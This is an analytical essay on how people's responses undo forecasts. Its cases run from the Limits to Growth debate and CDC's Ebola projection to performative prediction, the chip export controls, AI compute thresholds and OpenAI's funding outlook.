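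Critics thought this was still too little. The economists Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker reviewed the study in the *Washington Post* on the day of its launch and complained, according to Resources for the Future's *Limits to the Growth Debate*, that its results were very sensitive to particular assumptions about highly uncertain relationships. According to American Scientist, the most carefully argued rebuttal was *Models of Doom*, by a group at the University of Sussex. The group objected that World3 allowed for technical progress in some sectors but not in others. When they let resource supplies and pollution control improve a little every year, the collapse was postponed indefinitely.

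William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, attacked World2, the predecessor of World3, on similar grounds in 1973. Its builder, Jay Forrester, had estimated hardly any of its relationships from data, and he had left out technical progress, the discovery of new deposits, and prices, which lead people to use less of whatever becomes scarce. Nordhaus returned to the argument in *Lethal Model 2* (1992), after the MIT team published a sequel. He accepted that scarce resources and environmental damage would slow growth, but argued that technical progress would add much more to growth than they took away.

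A short calculation shows how the two camps could reach opposite conclusions from similar models. Suppose a resource would last 250 years at today's rate of use, and output grows by 3% a year. If each unit of output always needs the same amount of the resource, it runs out in about 71 years. If the amount per unit falls by 1% a year, total use still grows by about 2% a year, and the resource lasts about 90 years. If the amount per unit falls by 4% a year, total use shrinks by about 1% a year, and all future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's rate, so the resource never runs out. The outcome depends on whether efficiency improves faster than output grows, so a modeller's assumption about this determines the result.

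The Sussex group's version has its own weakness: it lets improvement continue every year without delay or limit. Resilience's *Re-reading The Limits to Growth* makes this criticism of economists and technologists in general, arguing that their models assume rapid corrections. Neither side could settle the disagreement by running its model again. A more useful later exercise used World3 to calculate how fast several technologies would need to improve to prevent a collapse, and compared those rates with actual ones.

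World3 has matched data better than its reputation suggests. University of Leeds' *Limits To Growth* describes the scenarios as often very accurate and cites a 2008 study by Graham Turner, who found that thirty years of data matched the standard run best. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, summarised a comparison with four scenarios from the 2004 edition. The two closest were a version of business as usual with larger resources, which ends in collapse, and the "comprehensive technology" scenario, which ends in a milder decline. These two scenarios stay close together until about the present. The data therefore support the model's account of growth, which the scenarios largely share, but as in year 9 of the toy model, they provide little evidence about the response, where the scenarios differ.

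The main defence of *The Limits to Growth* is that its runs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", meaning indications of how the system tends to behave. *Beyond the Limits* (Meadows, Meadows and Randers) restated the 1972 conclusion with its condition attached: if growth trends continue unchanged, the world will reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result is a sudden decline. This defence works for the standard run, and one of that run's conditions no longer holds, because the growth rate of world population has more than halved since the late 1960s. The defence works less well for the technology runs, which did include a response. *The Limits to Growth* used them to argue that technology alone would not be enough to prevent collapse, and that claim about the world is open to the critics' objections.

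### The Ebola projection

The CDC's Ebola projection of September 2014 allows a stricter test, because the modellers ran it with and without a response and the outcome was known within four months. The headline run, which assumed no response, projected 550,000 reported cases across Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. *West Africa* (2015), an aid fact sheet from the following day, lists 8,478 cases in Liberia and 10,340 in Sierra Leone, so the projection was 29 times the reported total.

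The same model did well over a short period. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues checked it against cases reported about two weeks after their data ended. It estimated 2,618 cases for Liberia, where the authorities had reported 2,407, and 1,505 for Sierra Leone, where they had reported 1,620. The modellers warned that a spontaneous change in burials or in contact with the sick could alter the trend. They also said it might be better to project only about three months ahead, whereas the January figure was for a date nearly five months after the data ended.

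The model's own numbers explain how much a response could do. A patient is infectious for six days. At the daily rates for the three kinds of care, a patient in Liberia without isolation infects 1.8 other people, one in safer care at home 0.18, and one in a treatment unit 0.12. At first 10% of patients were in treatment units and 8% in safer care at home, so the average patient infected

0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5 people.

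If those shares rise to 25% and 45%, the average falls to about 0.65. An epidemic shrinks whenever this average is below 1, and on these figures that happens once about half of all patients receive safer care of either kind. At CDC's target of 70%, cases fall roughly as fast as they had risen.

Meltzer and colleagues also varied the delay by starting the same programme on three different dates. The programme moved patients into treatment units over 90 days, until the units held 70% of them.

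| Start of the programme | Highest number of new cases a day |
|---|---|
| 23 September 2014 | 1,335 |
| 23 October 2014 | 4,178 |
| 22 November 2014 | 10,184 on 20 January, and still rising |

A month's delay in the response roughly triples the peak number of Ebola cases, because cases that double every 20 days multiply by 2.8 in 30 days, before the programme has any effect. In the toy model, by contrast, pressure grows by a fixed amount, so each year of delay adds at most 10.

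Thomas Frieden, then CDC's director, defended the model by citing its runs with a response. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, reported that it had predicted 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January 2015 if people took urgent action, close to the 8,500 to 24,000 that occurred. (The upper figures allow for unreported cases.) This was far more accurate than the headline run. However, the table's programme with a 23 September start is also a prompt response, and its peak of 1,335 new cases a day is about 22 times the daily average Liberia reported in its worst week. That programme relied on treatment units alone, while the more accurate run also assumed that safer care at home would spread quickly. Including a response was again not enough, because its size and form also had to be about right.

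Frieden and Damon also claimed that the worst-case figures had helped stimulate "a massive global response". On this view, the response that the projection prompted kept it from coming true. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues supported the claim in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*. They cited aid, which reached about $2.2 billion by March 2015, and an estimate that treatment units and safer community care prevented about 9,100 cases in Liberia between 23 September and the end of October.

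The order of events counts against the strong form of this defence. *Impact of interventions and the incidence of ebola virus disease in Liberia* (Kirsch, Moseson and colleagues, 2017) compares a timeline of the response with the average number of people each case infected. That number fell below 1 on 24 September. Sheridan (2014) reported the release of CDC's projection on 23 September. Officials had seen the model's results earlier in the month, and these may have influenced the large American commitment of 16 September. But donors had paid out only $106 million in Liberia before cases peaked in mid-September, and the great majority of treatment beds opened after the decline had begun. Kirsch and colleagues attribute much of the decline to changes in behaviour within Liberian communities, along with local leadership and a reorganisation of the government's effort in August and September.

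So the projection probably helped to bring aid, and the aid may have shortened the epidemic, especially in Sierra Leone, where cases peaked later. But the aid can't have caused cases to start falling in Liberia, and that decline accounts for most of the gap between forecast and outcome. The American military also had to adapt its aid, and by 19 November it had cut its planned treatment centres in Liberia from 17 to 10, according to Associated Press' *US official drops worst-case Ebola estimate* (2014).

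CDC's forecast was one of many that were too high. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 studies and found that 18 of the 22 models that forecast cases assuming no additional response were too high. The average percentage error grew by 29% with each additional week ahead, which would multiply it almost thirteenfold over ten weeks. Forecasts that damped growth, for instance by letting transmission decay over time, had 90% less error.

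A damping term is a crude way to model a response. It does not specify who will respond or why, and it may capture uneven exposure to the virus as well as changed behaviour. This is useful to a forecaster because the term improves the forecast even when the cause of the slowdown is unclear. But the improvement was measured in an epidemic that people did bring under control, and the same term would have made the forecasts worse if they had failed.

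### The Lucas critique

The Ebola modellers held behaviour fixed while the danger grew. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a related mistake, holding behaviour fixed while policy changes. Governments at the time used large statistical models, estimated from past data, to predict the effects of new economic policies. Lucas objected that the relations in these models reflected how people behaved under the old policy. People base their plans partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes their plans, and the old relations may no longer hold.

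The trade-off between inflation and unemployment was one of his examples. Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by one point for every point of inflation above that. For years inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, and everybody expects 2%. The data then fit a simple rule:

unemployment = 8% − inflation

A government that trusts the rule might aim for 6% inflation to bring unemployment down to 2%. This works only as long as people keep expecting 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 6%. The rule described the past accurately, but it stopped holding because the government's use of it changed what people expected.

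The same objection applies to any response that a forecaster estimates from history, including the 0.5 in the toy model. If a government promises to compensate everyone after a collapse, people may do less to prevent one. A rule may apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. If developers can stop just short of that amount, the number of models above it before the rule takes effect is a poor guide to the number afterwards.

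Lucas wanted economists to derive behaviour from a model of people's aims and constraints, because these change less when policy changes. But the forecaster must then know the actors' aims and how they form expectations, and may be wrong about both. Lucas's critique also doesn't show how far a statistical relation will shift. When a policy change is small, or people barely notice it, the old relation may give better forecasts than an elaborate theory of motives.

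### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can itself be the new condition to which people respond. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is q when an influential forecaster publishes the probability p, and

q = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the forecaster publishes 0, nobody prepares and the probability is 0.8. Publishing 0.8 alarms people, and their precautions cut the probability to 0.32. The forecast is then self-defeating, since its publication has made the event less likely. A forecaster who corrects the mistake by publishing 0.32 reassures people too much, and the probability rises to 0.61. Publishing 0.61 brings it down to 0.44. If the forecaster continues in this way, the sequence runs

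0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54, 0.48, …

and closes in on 0.5. At 0.5 the correction stops, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. That value is a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after people have responded to it. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.6 and reverses its direction, which is why the sequence settles.

The forecasts would not settle if people's response were steeper than one for one. With q = 1.1 − 1.2p, the fixed point is again 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.6 gets 0.38, then 0.64, 0.33 and 0.71, moving further away each time until the forecasts jump between 0 and 1. The correct forecast is still 0.5, but repeated correction can't reach it. A forecaster who knows the equation can solve it directly, and one who doesn't could instead move just halfway towards each new result, which from 0.6 gives 0.49 and then 0.501.

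In this example, publishing the correct forecast of 0.5 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, while wrongly publishing 0.8 lowers it to 32%. A forecaster who cares mostly about preventing the disaster therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and Schubert suspected that people who issue "prediction-warnings" do so. Exaggerating also reduces trust, and if the audience learns to discount the forecaster's numbers, the 0.6 in the equation shrinks, which is the Lucas critique applied to forecasting.

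A public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, although social scientists once worried that this might be impossible in principle. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered a forecaster who could predict an outcome correctly in private and knew how people would react to a public forecast. They proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within bounds and changes continuously with the published number. Herbert Simon proved the corresponding result for elections the same year, where a published poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

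For a single probability, if the true value q changes continuously with the published value p, then at least one published value is correct. The difference q − p can't be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. A reader commenting on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* makes the same argument and notes that it extends to many numbers forecast at once.

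Without the continuity condition, a correct forecast may not exist. A government might, for example, prevent the disaster with certainty if the published probability is 0.5 or more, and do nothing otherwise, in which case the disaster is certain. Any forecast of 0.5 or more then makes the probability 0, and any lower forecast makes it 1, so no published number is correct. Some emergency plans have a similar trigger, coming into force at a stated level of risk.

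There may also be several correct forecasts. If a prediction that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, a forecast of 5% and a forecast of 95% might both prove accurate. The 1954 theorems guarantee at least one fixed point but don't identify the best one. They also assume that the forecaster knows the reaction function, which in practice is the hardest thing to find out.

### Performative prediction

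Computer scientists met the problem again when organisations began to act on the output of machine-learning models. A bank that refuses loans to people whom its model rates as risky changes who borrows, and therefore the data on which it trains the next model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a general form. They write θ for a model, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when people act on that model, and ℓ for a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. Two quantities follow:

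- The performative risk of θ is its average loss on D(θ), the outcomes that it brings about.
- The decoupled performative risk, DPR(θ, θ′), is the average loss of a model θ′ on the outcomes that θ brings about.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if, on the outcomes that it brings about, no other model would have predicted better. In symbols, a stable model θ\* is the value of θ that minimises DPR(θ\*, θ). Stability is the older idea of a fixed point, since retraining a stable model on the data that its use produces gives the same model back. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) say that without stability there is a game of cat and mouse, in which the learner keeps updating a model whose use has made it inaccurate.

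If predictions have no effect on outcomes, optimal and stable models coincide. They also coincide in the example above, where publishing 0.5 is both stable and optimal under the Brier score. They differ in the bank run, where gloomier forecasts make failure more likely. Suppose the probability of failure is q = 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the published forecast. The only stable forecast is again 0.5, but its average Brier score of 0.25 is the worst of any forecast. Publishing 0 leads to a failure probability of 0.2 and an average score of 0.2, and publishing 1 gives the same score. These two forecasts are optimal, although each is off by 0.2 from the resulting probability of failure, because they make the outcome easier to predict.

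The outcomes 0 and 1 are not equally good for a bank's customers, but the score rewards predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. A forecaster who wants to prevent a disaster therefore has to include the harm in the loss explicitly.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if outcomes are not too sensitive to the predictions. For a single probability and the Brier score, their condition reduces to the earlier one, that the probability of the outcome must change by less than the forecast does. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that this theory starts from assumptions about how smoothly people's behaviour changes, whereas related models start from what people want. The theory's approach is close to the opposite of Lucas's remedy. A forecaster who uses it needs only a bound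 on how strongly people react, but learns nothing about what they would do under an untried rule.

The basic theory also assumes that people respond fully before the next round of data. Later versions relax this assumption. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) covers work on populations whose present state depends on past states, and on settings with several predictors at once. The first extension brings back the delay in the toy model, where a forecaster may revise a warning before anyone has had time to act on it.

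*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) answers the question of 1954 most directly. It shows that accurate prediction is always possible, even without the continuity condition and however the predictions affect the outcome, if "accurate" means that no test from a chosen set can tell the predictions from the real outcomes. The paper also finds that such predictions are often undesirable. The government with the sharp trigger illustrates both findings. If a forecaster publishes 0.49 half of the time and 0.51 the other half, disaster will follow in half of the cases, and any test too coarse to separate 0.49 from 0.51 will find the forecasts accurate. The forecasts are still undesirable, because disaster follows every time the forecaster publishes 0.49 and never when the forecaster publishes 0.51.

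## How firms respond to new rules and shortages

To predict how a company will respond to a new rule or a shortage, forecasters have to work out its reaction function. They can easily consider too few responses, for instance only that the company will obey the rule or break it.

### Five possible responses

In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver described five responses to outside pressure, from the most passive to the most active. AI companies have used all of them:

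- Comply. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. It added privacy notices, a form for objections and an age check, and restored the service about four weeks later.
- Compromise. When the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.
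- Avoid. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models for text and images from the European Union because it found regulation there too unpredictable.
- Defy. The Dutch data protection authority fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building a database of faces from the web. Clearview replied that European law did not apply to it.
- Manipulate. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules.

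Oliver expected more resistance when a rule conflicts with an organisation's goals, when obeying brings it little money or standing, and when the authority has little power over it. These conditions help a forecaster rank the responses but not assign them probabilities.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold also model how the government responds to companies. A government begins by regulating conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving the same customers. The government can tolerate the evasion or extend its law beyond its borders. Google, for example, avoided liability under European copyright law by scanning books for Google Books in the United States, where fair use protected it, even though Europeans could use the service. An American court similarly ruled that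 Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which covers an American company's data wherever the company keeps it.

Evasion is more attractive when it is easier. Rules on software are easier to evade than rules on cars, because a company can supply software from almost anywhere, while customs officers can seize a car at the border. Even so, Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to close loopholes.

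### Threat rigidity

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) gives a reason to doubt the assumption in these accounts that a company surveys its options and picks a good one. It proposes that when something threatens the vital interests of a person, group or organisation, those involved take in less information, and control passes to fewer people nearer the top. Both changes favour the response the organisation already knows best. A company with falling sales may therefore cut costs and push harder to sell the product that customers are abandoning.

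A habitual response may be right when the threat is familiar, but it is more dangerous when the threat is new. Staw and his co-authors considered how rigidity can help as well as harm. They based their argument on earlier studies, including experiments on stress, and presented no new data. More than forty years later, DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigidity and when. Prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk, suggests that people facing a loss will often gamble to avoid it, which is hard to reconcile with a retreat into routine.

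Google's reaction to ChatGPT fits only half of the theory of threat rigidity. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and in April 2023 the company merged its two main AI laboratories. Control became more centralised, as the theory predicts, but the managers used it to change course and released a rival chatbot within months. The theory is therefore a reason to assign some probability to a poor response, especially to an unfamiliar threat, but a weak basis for predicting one in a particular case.

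### Predicted and actual costs of rules

The best record of forecasts about companies' responses comes from environmental and workplace rules. American agencies must estimate the cost of a major rule before they issue it, and the estimate depends on how they expect companies to comply. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such estimates with later assessments for 28 rules, a few of them from state or foreign regulators. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

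For the two main federal agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), estimates of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too high about as often as they were too low. This suggests that the agencies did not consistently fail to foresee how well companies would adapt. Much of the error in the total costs came from quantities, because the agencies misjudged how much pollution there would have been without the rule or companies did not fully comply. A company that ignores a rule spends less than the agency predicted, so disobedience can look like successful adaptation in the cost figures, even though the public gets less of the benefit.

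Companies' ingenuity mattered more when they could choose how to comply. Agencies consistently overestimated the unit costs of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. The earlier working paper by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), which covered 25 rules, gives the example of sulphur dioxide from power stations. Analysts had assumed that older boilers could burn a mixture with only 5% low-sulphur coal, but some plants found they could use 40%. Equipment for cleaning exhaust gases removed about 95% of the sulphur dioxide instead of the expected 80–85%. Early industry estimates of the cost were as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits sold for about $150 a ton when the paper appeared.

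In a smaller case from the same paper, officials expected that a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and lost three cows. But some adaptations that regulators expected did not happen. OSHA had counted on new smelting technologies to reduce workers' exposure to lead. Companies mostly gave workers respiratory protection instead, and the one American smelter using a promising new process went bankrupt.

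An agency can overestimate most costs without being biased, as Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, pointed out. Suppose a rule has a 75% chance of costing $50 million and a 25% chance of costing $250 million. The average is $100 million, so that is the unbiased estimate, yet it will be too high three times out of four. The average ratio of estimated to actual cost will also exceed 1:

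0.75 × (100 / 50) + 0.25 × (100 / 250) = 1.6

Simpson therefore used a regression to compare estimated with actual costs. He could not reject the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased, but he had only 18 pairs of figures, and a test on so few could easily miss a moderate bias. He thought inaccuracy was a larger problem than bias. He also cites a 2005 review by the Office of Management and Budget of 40 rules, which found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 roughly accurate estimates. This split is much more even than 14 against 3, although the two reviews share nine cases.

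The regulators' predictions of what companies would do were worse than these cost figures suggest. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton examined studies of 13 EPA rules in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021). For 10 of the rules (the abstract says "nearly 70 percent"), companies complied in ways the agency had not expected. Some paper mills moved away from bleached paper, so they needed less equipment to clean up after bleaching. Electricity companies whose regulators let them recover capital costs from customers invested in more equipment than the agency had projected, and those in competitive markets invested in less. The agency had also misjudged what conditions would have been without the rule in eight cases and allowed too little for new technology in six.

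All these samples over-represent rules with good data. Rules based on economic incentives are rare in practice, but they made up 8 of the 25 in the 1999 paper, and companies did best on them. So the reviews don't show how well companies adapt to an average rule, let alone to one on AI.

### The chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, reached both limits, with a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 4,992 (312 × 16).

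The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to change just one number. A month later it announced the A800, which had the same processing score as the A100 but a data rate of 400. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the data rate cut from 900 to 400. In Oliver's terms, Nvidia complied with the text of the rule while avoiding its purpose.

On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the data-rate test and added limits on processing power relative to chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the new limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The H20 was far slower than the H100 at calculation but read its memory faster, which helps when running a finished model.

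Chinese companies prepared for tighter rules as well. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery the following year. Smugglers supplied banned chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand to China in 2024. The range is wide because outsiders can observe little of the trade. Some smuggling was predictable. Lancieri and colleagues expect evading border controls to be worthwhile when goods are small, easy to disguise and highly profitable.

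Huawei meanwhile developed its own Ascend chips as substitutes. Each was weaker than Nvidia's best chip, so in 2025 Huawei connected 384 of them into one system. By one analysis, the system had more total computing power than Nvidia's leading 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity.

Days after the first controls, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described them as an attempt to strangle large parts of China's technology industry. But in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Its engineers made up for the H800's slower connections between chips by programming part of each chip to manage communication. According to Stanford's *AI Index*,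 the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a popular leaderboard fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A static forecast that treated the policy's aim as its outcome would have shown Chinese developers falling steadily behind as their chips aged.

The controls may have had an effect despite DeepSeek's success. The H800s were available only because of the gap in the first rule, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was chip restrictions rather than money. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. With more chips, Chinese developers might have taken the lead instead of just keeping up, and comparing models from before and after the controls can't rule that out.

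The American government's policy was less predictable than the companies' behaviour. In April 2025 it required licences to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. That summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in exchange for a 25% share. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 allowing case-by-case approval. From then on, the number of chips Nvidia could sell in China depended on Beijing's policy as much as on Washington's.

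| Step | Foreseeable from incentives alone? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia designs chips just below the limits | Yes. The lost sales were large and the change was cheap |
| Chinese companies stockpile chips | Yes. They had reason to expect tighter rules |
| The United States closes the gap in October 2023 | Mostly. The direction was clear, but not the date |
| Smugglers supply banned chips | Yes, but not how many |
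| Huawei develops substitutes | The attempt was, but not how many chips it could make |
| DeepSeek trains a strong model on weaker chips | The attempt was, but not its success |
| Washington permits sales for a share of revenue | No. Security and commercial aims pointed in opposite directions |
| Beijing discourages purchases | Hardly. China wanted both more chips and less dependence |

In each case where the answer is a clear yes, a company or a smuggler stood to make money and had an obvious way to do it. Incentives were less useful for predicting quantities, technical success, or what governments with conflicting goals would do.

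### Compute thresholds

Legislators who want to regulate AI models must also choose what to measure, and most have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's bill SB 1047 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and legislators later added a condition that the computation cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

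A developer can stay just below such a threshold and lose little performance. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated in early work that a language model's prediction error is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power of 0.05. A developer that planned to exceed the threshold by 20% could instead keep to it and accept an error about 0.9% higher (1.2^0.05 ≈ 1.009). If complying with the rule costs more than this loss is worth, the developer has a reason to stop at the threshold. But if leading developers quadruple their training computation every year, they increase it by 20% in about seven weeks, so a company that stays below the threshold soon falls behind.

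Companies can also make models more capable in ways that training computation does not measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives OpenAI's o1 as an example. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering, so its results improve with more computation at the time of use. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold, but it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. OpenAI had commercial reasons for training models this way, so the example shows that a threshold can miss capable models even when nobody is trying to avoid it.

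In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains" and distinguish three sources: more computation when the model is used, additions such as software tools and teams of AI agents, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. In one example, a technique for combining many attempts at an answer let a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's much more capable o3-mini. In another, Google's Big Sleep, a language model combined with tools for reading and testing code, found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Outsiders can add tools after a model's release, so a developer that tests the model beforehand cannot anticipate everything people will do with it.

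A company that wants to avoid a threshold can exploit ambiguity in the definition of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several open questions about what should count, such as computation used to generate artificial training data, restart a failed run, or apply an experimental technique that brings no improvement. If a regulated model discovers a better design and the developer uses it to train a cheaper successor, legislators also have to decide whether the rule covers the successor. These uncertainties give companies some freedom in what they count. Regulators who suspect companies of using that freedom may respond with audits, which take time without necessarily making anything safer.

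Paz (2025) goes further in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, claiming that companies may split up, modularise or rebrand systems to keep them out of a regulated category without making them much safer. This is plausible and resembles Nvidia's behaviour, but Paz names no case and gives no data, so it is better treated as a response to watch for than as an established one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a rule that applied directly to dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them or disclose them, although the public relies largely on developers for this information. Rules on how people use AI could also lead some companies to avoid it because of the paperwork. Under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment of the platform's algorithm.

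They propose regulating the company instead. In their example, the law would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or planned to do so in the current one. The company would still be covered if it shifted computation from training to use, or replaced one large model with many small ones. The law could also cover risks that are not tied to any single model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

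Companies could respond to this trigger too. They might divide research among affiliates or record some of it as another kind of expense, which is presumably why Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for covering groups of closely related companies. A large firm would probably find it harder to hide a billion dollars of spending than to dispute how many operations to count. The more serious weakness is that, if cheap models can catch up by using more computation when they run, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss some capable developers and anyone who modifies a model whose weights are public. Goemans and colleagues, many of them employed by Google DeepMind, therefore recommend adding oversight of systems, AI agents and cloud providers, and measures to make society more resilient.

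In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, a law that combines a computation threshold with a revenue threshold. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it, and it reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law therefore accounts for developers moving computation into later stages of training, but not for them moving it to when the model is used.

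### Forecasts that developers would run out of text

A shortage can put as much pressure on a company as a new regulation can. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, forecast that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026 if training datasets kept growing as they had been. They expected lower-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

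In 2024 they moved the main date back, estimating that there were about 300 trillion usable tokens (words or parts of words) of public human text and that developers would use them all between 2026 and 2032. Much of this change came from better knowledge of the available text. Experiments had found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as curated collections, and that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss.

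The calculation is similar to the one for a mineral in *The Limits to Growth*. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated stock. If the largest dataset grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, it reaches 300 trillion in

ln(20) / ln(2.4) ≈ 3.4 years.

Tripling the stock adds only about 1.3 years, whereas cutting the annual growth factor to 1.5 extends the period to 7.4 years. An error in the estimated supply therefore affects the forecast less than a change in developers' behaviour does.

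Developers changed their methods. OpenAI bought licences from publishers, including News Corp, and from the discussion site Reddit. According to the *New York Times*, it also transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. Companies began to generate more training data with their own models, and gave them mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that OpenAI made heavy use of artificial data to train its reasoning models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that the industry had reached "peak data" and that the established form of training would end, but models kept improving afterwards.

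Artificial data has limits. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models degrade, because rare features of the original data disappear. Other researchers replied that this depends on replacing the human data, and that the damage stays limited when developers keep the human data and add artificial data to it. Developers can avoid much of the difficulty on problems with checkable answers, because they can discard the wrong ones, but they have no comparable check for whether an essay is good or a business decision is wise.

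The 2022 date has passed and progress has not halted, but Villalobos and colleagues never predicted a halt, and their forecast was conditional on existing trends. Most of the period in their revised forecast is still ahead. A forecaster could reasonably expect developers to exhaust public human text and still be unsure how much the shortage will slow them down. Lancieri and colleagues expect access to high-quality data to replace computing power as the main bottleneck, which would give companies that own private data an advantage.

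### Forecasts that OpenAI would run out of money

In August 2023 *Analytics India Magazine* suggested that OpenAI might go bankrupt by the end of 2024, citing an estimate that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run, or about $256 million a year. Microsoft had reportedly agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion, enough to cover this expense for almost forty years. OpenAI had far larger costs for research and staff, but the daily figure alone did not support the forecast, even if the company changed nothing.

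OpenAI also responded by expanding its sales of subscriptions and model access, and it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. In March 2025 it announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, and that October it restructured in a way that made it easier for investors to hold shares. In January 2026 it announced plans to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Meanwhile its spending rose sharply, and it reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024. The fundraising disproved the early forecast, but it also let OpenAI take on commitments that require more fundraising later.

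In September 2025 *The Information* reported that OpenAI expected to use up about $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029. Two months later the bank HSBC estimated that the company would need at least another $207 billion by 2030 to carry out its plans. In January 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby predicted that OpenAI would run out of money within eighteen months, by mid-2027.

HSBC's figure is a funding gap under a particular plan, not a forecast of insolvency. The gap shrinks if revenue grows faster than the bank assumed. If revenue grows more slowly, OpenAI could delay data centres, renegotiate contracts, sell more shares or merge with a richer company. But suppliers may refuse to release OpenAI from its contracts, and it may lose customers to rivals if it cuts back on computing power. Managers may also keep to an expansion plan for too long because of threat rigidity.

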